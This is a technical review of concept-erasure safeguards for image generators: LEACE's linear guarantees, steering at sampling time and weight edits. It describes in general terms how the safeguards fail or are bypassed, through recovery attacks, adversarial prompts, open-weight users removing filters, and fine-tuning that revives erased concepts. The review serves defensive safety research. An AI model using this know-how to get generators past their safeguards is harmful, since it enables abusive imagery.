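Removal can leave a model able to produce some features of a concept but not others. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 concepts and six erasure methods using directions taken from the original model. Some pictures again showed a texture or part of the erased concept, but not the whole concept in its scene.

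The results differed between objects and styles. In models edited with UCE, a detector found the erased object in 62% to 100% of pictures of trucks, cats, fire hydrants and bicycles. For styles, the rates were 0% for Monet, 6% for Kirchner and 15% for Van Gogh, but 78% for Seurat. Seurat painted with small dots, and this distinctive texture may be enough to trigger a detector even if the rest of the style is missing. With random directions, the rate was at most 4% for each of these concepts.

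The detector's rates therefore overstate how often the complete concept returned. They also do not prove that the edited model had kept the concept, because the directions carried information from the original model. The low rates for most styles apply only to the directions and strengths that Shi and colleagues tested.

### Why some of the concept survives

The removed direction may have held only the most recognisable part of the concept. In examples from Cai and colleagues, SAFREE suppressed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots, and SAFER's direction from *Water Lilies* missed some of Monet's other work. If so, different kinds of examples will help, but more pictures of the same kind won't. The number of directions needed could still be large, particularly if the concept follows a curve through many dimensions.

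A poor estimate of the direction could leave similar traces even if one direction were enough. The prompts or pictures may share an irrelevant feature, or the concept's name may poorly describe what the denoiser draws. In PARSE's results, CCE succeeded far more often without the vocabulary search, which shows that the choice of words matters. But the search may also have found missing parts of the concept, so the result doesn't separate a bad estimate from an incomplete one. A better test would keep a single direction and estimate it from more examples of the same kind. Small errors don't always matter, since SHIFT's nudity directions for one version of FLUX.1 also worked on another.

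The concept may also reach the image by another route, in which case removing even a perfect direction at the edited layer would fail. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this when they combined SuMa with other erasure methods. CCE still succeeded in 47% to 54% of cases with UCE, which changes what the cross-attention layers output for a concept, compared with 7% to 18% with ESD, which trains the model's final noise prediction. Changing the layers' outputs for the known vectors was evidently not enough to control the finished image. Refitting a probe on the edited layer, as Jiang did, would help show whether the concept had reached the image another way.

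## Do linear erasure guarantees hold for image generation?

SuMa and PARSE add directions until an attack mostly fails, which doesn't prove that the concept is completely gone. Least-squares concept erasure, introduced in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) and developed on language models, edits a layer's activations so that provably no linear predictor can detect a chosen concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The proof covers linear predictors at one layer, for inputs like those used to fit the eraser. A diffusion model departs from each of these conditions.

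### What the guarantee says

Let $X$ be an activation and let $Z$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear predictor outputs $a\cdot X + b$, and a loss $L$ measures how wrong that output is. The activations linearly guard the concept if, for every convex loss, the best linear predictor does no better on average than the best constant guess:

$$\min_{a,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(a\cdot X+b,\ Z)\big] = \min_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(b,\ Z)\big]$$

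A loss is convex if averaging several predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their separate losses. Squared error and the usual loss for logistic regression are convex.

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when the activations have the same mean with and without the concept, or equivalently, when every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with $Z$.

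Convexity explains why equal means are enough. Replacing each activation with its group's mean replaces the predictions in that group with their average, which can't raise the expected loss. If the two means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every input, so the original predictor did no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, a predictor with a small slope along the difference has a lower squared error than any constant.

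The two conditions match because of an identity that EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, derives in a follow-up to LEACE:

$$\text{Cov}(X,Z) = p(1-p)\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=0]$$

Here $p$ is the share of examples with the concept, so $p(1-p)$ is a number and the covariance is a multiple of the vector $\delta$. Removing one direction is therefore enough for a two-class concept, even if the activations that show it spread over many dimensions. This is why refitting probes, as Jiang did, can take many more rounds than necessary.

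### Why a shift guards nothing

Suppose a safeguard subtracts the same vector $c$ from every activation. If the group means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the gap between them afterwards is

$$(\mu_1 - c) - (\mu_0 - c) = \mu_1 - \mu_0 = \delta$$

The gap is unchanged for any choice of $c$, including $\delta$ itself. Projecting out $\delta$ with $P = I - \delta\delta^\top/\|\delta\|^2$ gives

$$P\mu_1 - P\mu_0 = P\delta = 0$$

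so the means agree.

| Edit | Gap between the means afterwards | Linearly guarded? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the same vector from every activation | $\delta$ | No |
| Project out $\delta$ | 0 | Yes |
| Reflect along $\delta$ | $-\delta$ | No |
| Subtract $\delta$ only when the concept is present | 0 | Yes |

Li and colleagues' vectors add a constant shift to the bottleneck activations. A linear probe that could detect nudity before the shift can detect it equally well afterwards if its constant $b$ is adjusted. The shift therefore doesn't provide guardedness, which protects against every linear predictor, including one fitted after the edit. The vectors still made inappropriate images less common. This is possible because the denoiser's weights are fixed, so a shift can move activations out of the range where it generates nudity.

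CASteer removed more nudity on SDXL with reflection than with projection, even though a plain reflection only swaps the two groups' positions and leaves the concept as easy to predict as before. Success at reducing how often a concept appears therefore doesn't imply success at hiding it from predictors, or vice versa.

The last edit in the table requires a label for every input. EleutherAI shows that, if labels are available, the smallest edit that achieves guardedness is

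$$X' = X + (p - Z)\,\delta$$

When the two groups are the same size, this moves each group towards the other by half of $\delta$. EleutherAI later derived the best edit that doesn't use the label, allowing any function of the activation. Semantic Surgery is more like the version that uses the label, because it estimates whether a prompt contains the concept and subtracts a vector only if it does.

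A shift that depends on the label can also make the concept easier to detect. Suppose a number is 0 or 2 with equal probability in images without the concept, and is 2 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise in images with it. If the two groups are equally common, the best guess from this number is right 62.5% of the time. The group means are 1 and 1.5, so the edit adds 0.25 to the first group and subtracts 0.25 from the second, which makes both means 1.25. But the first group now has the values 0.25 and 2.25, and the second has −0.25 and 1.75, so a nonlinear predictor can identify the concept every time.

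EleutherAI found in preliminary experiments that new networks trained on the edited data often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original data. A frozen denoiser can't learn to use the traces the edit leaves, although it might already respond to some of them.

### How LEACE keeps the change small

Many projections make the means equal. LEACE picks the one with the smallest average squared change:

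$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ "whitens" the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the whitened covariance between activation and label, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\text{Cov}(X,Z)$, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. If some directions don't vary at all, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. For a two-class concept, the formula simplifies to

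$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Like an ordinary projection, LEACE makes changes only along $\delta$, but it weights the coordinates differently when calculating how much to remove. Suppose $\delta = (1,1)$, the groups are equally large, and within each group the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ measured from the overall mean, an ordinary projection removes $(0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2)\delta$. LEACE removes $(0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2)\delta$, giving the first coordinate less weight because it varies more for reasons unrelated to the concept. Both methods guard the concept, but the average squared change is 2.1 with LEACE and 3.0 with the ordinary projection.

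The formula also keeps the overall mean fixed, which would be a problem for removal. Suppose half the fitting prompts contain nudity, and activations average 4 along $\delta$ with nudity and 0 without it. After LEACE, both groups average 2. No linear predictor can separate them, but a frozen denoiser might draw partial nudity for both. Subtracting a further 2 along $\delta$ from every activation would move both groups to 0, the original average without nudity. The theorem's guarantee holds equally for both versions because it concerns whether a linear predictor can separate the groups, not what the model draws.

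### What equal means can hide

Suppose the activations with a concept are (3, 1) and (1, 3), equally often, and all activations without it are (0, 0). The group means are (2, 2) and (0, 0), so we project out the direction (1, 1):

$$(3,1)\to(1,-1), \qquad (1,3)\to(-1,1), \qquad (0,0)\to(0,0)$$

Both means are now (0, 0). A linear predictor outputs $b+k$ and $b-k$ for the two activations with the concept, and $b$ for the one without it. If half the examples have the concept, its expected squared error is

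$$\tfrac12\big[(b-1)^2 + k^2\big] + \tfrac12 b^2$$

A slope of $k$ adds $k^2/2$ to the error, so the best linear predictor has $k=0$ and makes the same guess for every input. But the absolute difference between the coordinates is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so this difference always identifies the concept.

Even linear scores can retain some information about the concept, because guardedness concerns convex losses, not accuracy. In the same example, the rule "the first coordinate is above 0.5" classifies three quarters of examples correctly, while a constant guess gets half right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a random example with the concept above one without it. If the scores are −1, −1 and 2 with the concept and always 0 without it, both means are 0, but an example without the concept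 ranks higher two times out of three.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes equal means overall from equal means within each category of a task. Suppose a concept raises a coordinate by 1 in beach scenes and lowers it by 1 in studio portraits. If the two kinds of scene are equally common, the overall difference in means is zero and LEACE does not change this coordinate. A network with information about the setting can still recover the concept from the coordinate. Sonthalia and colleagues found that the same concept can move activations in different directions in different settings, so these effects could cancel in practice.

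### Where a diffusion model departs from the theory

A denoiser is a nonlinear network, so it could compute a quantity such as the absolute difference in the example. Even a single cross-attention layer may be enough to make the means differ again. For a given image, the score that compares a query with a token's key is linear in the token's embedding, but the softmax then exponentiates it. If the score equals the first coordinate, it is 1 or −1 with the concept and 0 without it. The exponentials then average about 1.54 with the concept and 1 without it, before the softmax rescales them to add up to one.

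Attention can also combine tokens that separately carry no information about the concept. Suppose two tokens each carry the number 1 or −1, chosen at random, and the numbers match when the concept is present and are opposite when it is absent. Each number is 1 half the time in both cases, so even a nonlinear predictor could not detect the concept from one token. But the product of the two numbers is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, and both can come from prompt tokens in a text encoder or in the joint attention of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Perfectly erasing the concept from each token separately could therefore leave it in the prompt as a whole. According to *ACE* (Carter, 2025), working token by token has a related problem, because blanking out a concept's own tokens fails when other words evoke it.

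The guarantee also applies only to the representation the eraser edits. An eraser at the U-Net bottleneck can't affect what the skip connections carry past it. The model receives the prompt again at every sampling step, and Saha and colleagues say this repetition steers the image towards the prompt. If the eraser acts on the prompt embedding instead, cross-attention adds its output to image features that may already contain the concept.

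For language models, Belrose and colleagues use "concept scrubbing", which erases a concept at every layer. Doing the same in FLUX.1-schnell, which has 57 blocks and runs for four steps, would take 228 erasers if each block had its own at each step. Each eraser's guarantee would hold only until the next nonlinear operation. After the last eraser, the image still has to pass through the autoencoder's nonlinear decoder.

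A linear eraser also has to make the class means equal for the prompts people will use, but those means can only be estimated from a sample. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, fitted LEACE to 512-dimensional features from an image classifier. A linear probe could still tell pairs of classes apart with 58.5% to 59.8% accuracy on new images, compared with about 51% on the images used for fitting.

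Rounding had a much larger effect. When Sharma and Khattar fitted both the eraser and a probe in single precision, the probe reached 83% to 96% accuracy on erased features. In double precision, accuracy returned to about 51%. A probe trained by gradient descent did not detect the problem. Image generators often run at lower precision than either, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would still need to be checked on the running model.

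A prompt embedding is also much larger than those features. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it has 77 vectors of 768 numbers, or 59,136 numbers in total, and its full covariance matrix would have about 3.5 billion entries. Erasing a concept from the average of these vectors is easier, but the concept can remain in the individual vectors. For example, if a concept moves one token's vector by (1, 1) and another's by (1, −1), their average moves by (1, 0). Removing the first coordinate erases the concept from the average but leaves shifts of (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the token vectors.

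Linear erasure is hardest to guarantee for unusual prompts. If a new kind of prompt has a gap of $\delta'$, projection leaves a gap of $P\delta'$, which is zero only if $\delta'$ is parallel to $\delta$. For the step from two to three in a CLIP encoder, Sonthalia and colleagues found cosines of at most 0.29 between settings. If the removed direction has a cosine of 0.29 with the change, 96% of the change's length remains. Guardedness also concerns averages over many prompts, but a user needs only one prompt that restores the concept, such as the painting title that restored Van Gogh's style in Chen and colleagues' example.

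Nor does the guarantee survive changes to earlier layers, as Sharma and Khattar show, because it concerns only the current representation.

### The closest tests on image generators

No published study seems to have applied LEACE to an image generator. The closest is *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which tested two closely related methods, SAL and fair PCA, on the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3. SAL projects out the directions in which activations vary together with the concept. Fair PCA finds a smaller space that keeps as much of the embeddings' variation as possible while excluding differences between groups. Belrose and colleagues show that both can achieve linear guardedness.

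FairImagen's version of fair PCA works as follows:

1. Collect prompts labelled by gender or race, such as "a lady playing computer", and average each prompt's token vectors.
2. Find a projection that preserves variation among these averages, with a penalty for information about the group.
3. Apply this projection to the averaged vector and to every token vector of a new prompt.
4. Add a random amount of one group's direction back to the averaged vector.

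The penalty in step 2 allows some group information to remain, so it doesn't guarantee equal means. Fitting to averages and then editing tokens also has the weakness described above.

Fu and colleagues generated images for 100 professions and measured how evenly the images were divided between groups, on a scale from 0 (all one group) to 1 (an even split). With two genders, a score of $s$ means the larger group's average share is $1-s/2$.

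| Method | Gender score | Larger gender's share | Race score | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.167 | 92% | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| SAL | 0.217 | 89% | 0.262 | 0.779 | 0.602 |
| Gender or race vector added | 0.507 | 75% | 0.370 | 0.776 | 0.553 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 72% | 0.389 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Group written into each prompt | 0.732 | 63% | 0.444 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

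The last two columns come from the gender test. The added vector is Fu and colleagues' version of Li and colleagues' method, applied to the prompt embedding.

SAL barely changed the gender balance, and the theory gives little reason to expect more. A prompt for a picture of a CEO doesn't mention gender, but the denoiser still has to generate a person who looks like a man or a woman. If most CEOs in its training images were men, it can keep generating men even when the embedding contains no separate information about gender. Adding a constant vector did much better, although it doesn't make gender any harder to predict from the embedding.

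FairImagen's better score also depends on the random noise in step 4, which puts information back, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the projection alone. Without the noise, results could look overly neutral, such as a man with feminine features. More noise made the groups more balanced, but the images matched their prompts less well.

FairImagen still produced mostly men for prompts such as "a middle ages blacksmith" and "the Pope", so some gender information clearly survived. Fu and colleagues count this as a strength because the prompts imply a man, but it would be a failure in a safeguard, since the denoiser could still recover the attribute that was supposed to be removed from the rest of the prompt. The experiment also measures balance between groups, not how well guardedness would keep a concept out of images altogether.

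*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) discusses another related method, DebiasVL, which learns a projection that brings pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" together. The paper itself uses precomputed attribute vectors instead, and reports that they are very effective at reducing bias in recent transformer-based generators. Here too, simple vectors worked well on a frozen model, although they carry no erasure guarantee.

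The covariance weighting in LEACE has a counterpart in CARE, a removal method that Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. CARE edits the value vectors in cross-attention, as AdaVD does, but first adjusts the concept's value $t$ using values $b_1, \dots, b_M$ for concepts that it should preserve:

$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} b_m b_m^\top + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

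This adjustment gives less weight to features that the preserved concepts use heavily. It fades as $\gamma$ grows, and CARE becomes AdaVD. When removing Snoopy, CARE lowered Snoopy's CLIP score slightly further than AdaVD (19.4 against 20.3) and changed Mickey less (an FID of 4.4 against 5.7). The advantage didn't always hold when removing several concepts at once. With Snoopy and Mickey removed together, CARE left Mickey with a CLIP score of 22.6, against 19.9 for AdaVD.

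CARE offers no guardedness guarantee, even at full strength. LEACE uses the covariance to set how much of $\delta$ to remove, but still removes it along $\delta$, while CARE removes the part of each value along the adjusted direction $d$. If $t = (1, 1)$ and the matrix in brackets has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, then $d = (0.25, 1)$, and projecting it out of $t$ leaves about (0.71, −0.18). Much of the first feature remains because the preserved concepts use it. This helps preserve Mickey, but a predictor could still use what remains to detect the target.

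*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of proof. Its method changes a layer's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0+\Delta W$ and requires $\Delta W\,C = 0$, where the columns of $C$ are embeddings of concepts to preserve. The layer's output for those concepts, and for any linear combination of their embeddings, therefore stays exactly the same. UCE can't guarantee this because it balances removal and preservation in a single squared error. On Stable Diffusion and FLUX, the double-projection method matched or beat earlier ones at removal and preserved other concepts better.

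The edit also makes the layer produce the same output for the target's embedding as for a chosen substitute's, provided the target isn't a combination of preserved concepts. This equality is guaranteed only for the specific embedding the user supplied. A synonym has a different embedding, which the edit may move too little or too far. Zhang and colleagues prove only preservation for a whole space of inputs, whereas LEACE proves that a concept is unreadable on average.

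### Hiding a concept from nonlinear predictors

Before LEACE, Ravfogel and colleagues framed linear erasure as a game. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a projection of limited rank chosen to prevent this. In a second paper from 2022, *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, Ravfogel and colleagues extended the game to nonlinear predictors with kernel methods. A kernel method compares inputs as if it had first expanded each into a longer list of features, so a linear predictor on those features is nonlinear in the original input.

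In the two-point example, we can describe each activation by the features $(x, y, x^2, xy, y^2)$. After the linear projection, these features average $(0, 0, 1, −1, 1)$ for activations with the concept and are all zero for those without it. The concept can still be detected from the last three features, but a kernel eraser can remove the difference.

One difficulty is that the edited features may not correspond to any real activation. For example, moving both averages to the midpoint gives (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), but no activation has $x = 0$ and $x^2 = 0.5$. A denoiser needs an actual activation as its input, so the eraser has to find one whose features approximate the edited ones. Another difficulty is that protection against one kernel doesn't carry over to others, as Belrose and colleagues report from the kernel research. They think erasure against arbitrary nonlinear predictors may be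 intractable.

To hide a concept from every predictor, an eraser must make the whole distribution of activations the same with and without the concept. Newer methods, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls distributional erasure, aim for this. In a diffusion model, even this guarantee would cover only the representation the method edits, so the two matching tokens would still reveal the concept if the eraser treated them separately.

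### What perfect erasure costs

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can remain when a concept is completely hidden. A basic limit follows from information theory. If the edited activation $X'$ reveals nothing about $Z$, then

$$I(X';X) \le I(X';Z) + I(X';X\mid Z) \le H(X\mid Z)$$

because $I(X';Z)=0$. Here $I$ measures the information that two quantities share, and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the original activation once the concept is known.

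In the two-point example with equal groups, the activation carries 1.5 bits of information. One of those bits is whether the concept is present, so an eraser can keep at most 0.5 bits. A deterministic eraser keeps no information. Every activation without the concept is (0, 0), so the eraser maps them all to one point, and it must map both activations with the concept to the same point to hide whether the concept is present. The only way to preserve the difference between (3, 1) and (1, 3) is to send (0, 0) to one of two points at random, which would give a harmless input a random feature from images that contain the concept.

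The perfect erasure function in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also assumes that the activations take finitely many values and that their distribution is known. The paper acknowledges that this distribution may be hard to estimate from little data. The number of possible prompts is vast, so a sample would miss most of their embeddings.

Correlated concepts add to the loss. If nudity is more common in beach prompts than in office prompts, the word "beach" gives some information about nudity, so perfect erasure has to hide the setting too. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that entanglement between concepts limits unlearning in diffusion models more generally.

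For linear predictors, some of this loss is avoidable. SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, keeps linear guardedness while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label. Suppose the covariance with nudity points along (1, 0) and the covariance with the setting is (1, 1). Projecting out (1, 0) reduces the setting's covariance to (0, 1). The map $(x, y)\to(y, y)$ also sends (1, 0) to zero, but it leaves (1, 1) unchanged. No such map exists if the two covariances lie on the same line, because it would have to delete and preserve the same direction.

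Projection can also strengthen concepts that it doesn't target. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, studied CLIP embeddings, which users compare by the angle between them. They measured bias as the difference between an embedding's cosine similarities to two groups. Removing the component $P_Cv$ shortens the embedding $v$, so its bias on any perpendicular concept grows by the factor

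$$\frac{\|v\|}{\|v-P_Cv\|}$$

For $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, projecting out the first coordinate reduces the length from 1 to 0.8 and increases the other biases by 25%. Gerych and colleagues avoid this by rotating the embedding until it is equally similar to each group, which preserves its length. They didn't test image generators, but the same effect could occur wherever a generator rescales its activations to a standard length. SHIFT, for example, restores each token's original length after subtracting a concept, which enlarges what remains.

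*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) compared an older way of reducing bias in CLIP, which edits the finished embeddings, with methods based on fair PCA. The older method made the embeddings worse at several tasks unrelated to gender, and the fair PCA methods were more effective at reducing differences between demographic groups.

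## Who can rely on steering at sampling time as a safeguard?

The removal rates so far apply only when the safeguard is running, which depends on where in the system it is and who controls that part. SAFREE and InGuard don't change the model's weights, so a downloaded copy of the weights doesn't include the safeguard.

| Where the safeguard sits | Examples | Who has to keep it on |
|---|---|---|
| A hook in the sampling code | Li and colleagues' vectors, SHIFT, InGuard's check of half-finished images | Whoever runs the sampler, for every image |
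| A step before the denoiser | SAFREE, Semantic Surgery | Whoever runs the sampler, for every image |
| A separate adapter file | Concept Sliders, SPM | Whoever loads the model, who must also load the adapter at the right strength |
| Edited weights | ESD, UCE, MACE, TEA | Nobody during sampling, but whoever publishes or updates the model must supply the edited version |
| Training data | Removing nude images before training | Nobody after training |

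A concept direction can be applied through a hook, which is code that reads or changes values inside a network while it runs, or it can be merged into the network's weights. CASteer's vectors, for example, can be used either way, but only the merged version is included when someone copies the weights.

A steering safeguard restricts users only when the developer, or another organisation that deploys the model, runs the sampler. People who use a hosted service send a prompt and receive a picture, without access to the sampling code. People who download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, run that code themselves and decide what it includes. For example, a school that runs an open model on its own server can use steering to limit what its pupils generate. The developer can't use steering to limit the school, however accurate the concept direction is, because the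 school controls the sampling code.

People can still choose to steer their own copy of a model. Yoon and colleagues give the example of someone with post-traumatic stress disorder who finds pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing. That person has no reason to turn the safeguard off.

### What a hosted service gains

By steering at sampling time, a host can apply different settings to different customers or countries while running a single model. With SAFREE, for example, a service could store a separate list of unwanted phrases for each customer. If the host edited the weights instead, ten optional concepts would give 1,024 combinations, each of which might need its own copy of the model. Adapters would also avoid these extra copies, because the host can load only the adapters it needs.

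Hosted services already offer adjustable safety settings. Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX models, lets customers choose a tolerance from 0 (strictest) to 5 for each FLUX.2 request. At Cloudflare, which also offers a FLUX model, the default is 2. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* explains that customers can set filter thresholds for Google's Imagen models, and a setting in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* allows pictures of all people, only adults or nobody. The FLUX tolerance and Google's thresholds control filters rather than concept directions, but a host could offer a choice of steering strength in the same way. In each case, the provider decides how far customers can relax the setting.

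The host can also update the safeguard more quickly. If users find prompts that get past it, the host can add a phrase or replace a vector, and the change applies to everyone's next image. The host should still test the change first, since a new direction can damage related concepts. By contrast, Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that a developer can't withdraw every copy of an open-weight model after a vulnerability is found.

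Steering still fails on some adversarial prompts, and the guarantees of linear erasure don't cover them, so a host has good reason to add other protections. Google Cloud says that in its hosted image service, the model may refuse a request, or separate filters may block the prompt or the finished picture. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, compares uploaded images with a database of known child abuse material, has people review flagged content and can disable accounts. Its business customers can attach an identifier to each request, which helps trace misuse to a particular user. A host can't apply any of these protections when someone runs a downloaded model privately.

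The tests in *InGuard* give an idea of what working inside the model adds to ordinary filters. They compared the complete InGuard system with a conventional pair of filters, one for prompts and one for finished images, on five open-weight models:

| Measure | No safeguard | Conventional filters | InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a safe outcome | 44–57% | 97.0–98.8% | 97.9–98.8% |
| Harmless requests blocked or altered | – | 9.3–10.6% | 2.6–4.5% |

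Because a blocked request counts as a safe outcome, conventional filters achieved nearly all of the safety gain without steering. InGuard improved on them mainly by disturbing fewer harmless requests, partly because it can edit a borderline prompt instead of refusing it. The two systems had different prompt classifiers and thresholds, so this advantage can't be attributed to the embedding edit alone. The test prompts described real images and weren't designed to defeat safeguards, so the rates could be worse against a determined attacker.

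### What steering costs to run

Yoon and colleagues timed several methods for removing nudity on one A6000 graphics card, with 100 sampling steps per image:

| Method | One-off training or editing | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | about 4,500 s | 6.78 s |
| Concept Ablation | about 484 s | 5.94 s |
| UCE | about 1 s | 6.78 s |
| RECE | about 3 s | 6.80 s |
| SLD, strongest setting | none | 9.82 s |
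| SAFREE | none | 9.85 s |

SAFREE took 3.07 seconds (45%) longer per image than ESD or UCE. It avoids the 75 minutes of training that ESD needs, but the extra time per image outweighs that saving after about 1,500 images. It is slower overall than UCE from the first image. Over a million images, the extra time would total about 850 hours on that card. The text encoder that Farashah and colleagues retrained avoids this extra time.

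Small differences in time in the table may not mean much. Concept Ablation and UCE both change 2.23% of the model's weights and add no work during sampling, yet their times differ by 0.84 seconds.

SAFREE's implementation may also account for some of the time it adds. The extra 3.07 seconds is enough for about 45 ordinary sampling steps, although SAFREE typically uses the filtered prompt for only five to seven. Other kinds of steering should add much less time. Adding a fixed vector to the bottleneck, as Li and colleagues do, takes very little computation compared with a pass through the denoiser.

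InGuard's classifiers add fewer parameters than conventional filters do. A conventional prompt filter needs its own language model, which had 282 million parameters in the comparison. InGuard's prompt classifier needs only 6 to 16 million because it uses embeddings that the image generator has already computed. In total, InGuard adds about 100 million parameters, compared with 370.6 million for the conventional filters.

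InGuard also checks the predicted clean image partway through sampling, using a detector almost as accurate as one applied to the finished image. When it stops a request at that point, it skips 50% to 55.6% of the sampling steps. The average saving depends on how many requests it stops. If a service stopped one request in ten this way and saved half the steps each time, it would run 5% fewer steps in total.

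These figures count parameters and steps, not response time or the cost of running a service. They also leave out the prompt edit, which needs 40 extra runs of the text encoder for a 40-token prompt. In some models, that encoder has several billion parameters. InGuard edits only prompts that its classifier considers risky, so most ordinary users wouldn't have to wait for it. On a generator that needs only a few sampling steps, however, this fixed amount of work would take up a larger share of the total time.

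### What remains when people download the model

Developers of open-weight models put some protections in the weights, some in the licence and some in their own services. For its FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs filters nude and pornographic images and known child abuse material out of the training data. It then trains the model further (fine-tuning) to suppress certain concepts. Both protections come with the downloaded weights. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (June 2026) describes filtering for harmful and illegal content across the whole FLUX family. The company has since released FLUX 3, which reached the EU market on 16 July 2026 according to Black Forest Labs (2026).

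The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* also lists protections outside the weights. The download includes filters for prompts and images, and the non-commercial licence requires users to use filters or review the images themselves. On the hosted FLUX.2 [pro], the company filters prompts, uploaded images and generated images, and attaches signed metadata to the generated images that identifies them as AI-generated.

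The licence creates a legal duty, but deployers can still run the model without the filters. Black Forest Labs may ask known deployers at random to show that they comply. The model card lists 223,253 downloads in one month, so these checks probably reach only a small share of the people who run the model.

A smaller model, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, has the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters. The page for NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* advises users to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls, and makes them responsible for keeping these up to date.

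Stability AI divides its protections similarly. According to its *Stable Safety*, the company filters the training data of models it develops alone, and filters prompts and finished images in its hosted applications. It also uses fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" before releasing a model. A LoRA merged into the weights would stay in every copy of the model, but one supplied as a separate file would work only for users who load it. Stability AI reported that from April 2024 to April 2025 its hosted service labelled images as AI-generated but its open models did not.

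Stability AI warns in the model card for *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* that filtering the training data doesn't guarantee the removal of all harmful content. It tested the model mainly in English and recommends that developers run their own tests and add safeguards suited to their products. Neither company lists steering during sampling among its protections. In an open release, steering would offer little protection unless the people running the model chose to use it.

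Protections in the weights can still make a large difference. Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside testing company, to try to make its models produce nonconsensual sexual images of real people and child abuse material. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, and human reviewers judged the results. Fine-tuning reduced the number of vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. Black Forest Labs also expects its models to be harder to alter than others, but the tests couldn't measure how well these protections survive deliberate changes to the weights.

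### Edits in the weights can weaken too

Further training can undo an edit even when nobody intends it to. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods and then fine-tuned the edited models on other, harmless concepts. They call the return of an erased concept concept resurgence. The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning, for three of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

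| Method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD lost nearly all of its effect on celebrities and objects, while UCE hardly changed. But UCE's stability doesn't necessarily mean its edits were strong. The prompts for unsafe content all had at least a 70% chance of producing an inappropriate image in the first place, so UCE had removed little that could return.

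Some erased objects also appeared when the prompt was for something else. For example, a model fine-tuned to erase cars generated one when prompted for an aeroplane. A user could therefore see an erased concept without trying to produce it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues use a simplified linear model to explain resurgence, the return of an erased concept after fine-tuning. In this model, erasure suppresses a concept subspace, and fine-tuning changes the weights along certain directions. If those directions overlap with the subspace at all, some of the concept returns. Because related concepts share features, it is hard to promise that an edit will survive every later update.

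UCE's stability may not extend to other kinds of fine-tuning. Liu and Zhang (2025) found in *Erased or Dormant* that concepts erased with UCE or ESD often reappeared in convincing detail after light fine-tuning.

A host that fine-tunes its own model can test it again and restore the edit before releasing the update. It can also keep a steering safeguard running alongside the edited weights, though it may need to estimate the directions again. SHIFT successfully reused directions between two versions of FLUX.1, which suggests that small updates might not always require new estimates. The original developer can't do any of this when someone else fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

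### What a removable safeguard can still prevent

Black Forest Labs accepts that no single measure stops all misuse, but argues that several layers can prevent it from becoming widespread. Protections in the weights make misuse require more skill, data and computing power. Filters in websites and apps then catch much of what gets through. In follow-up tests with Cinder, standard moderation of this kind nearly eliminated the remaining vulnerabilities.

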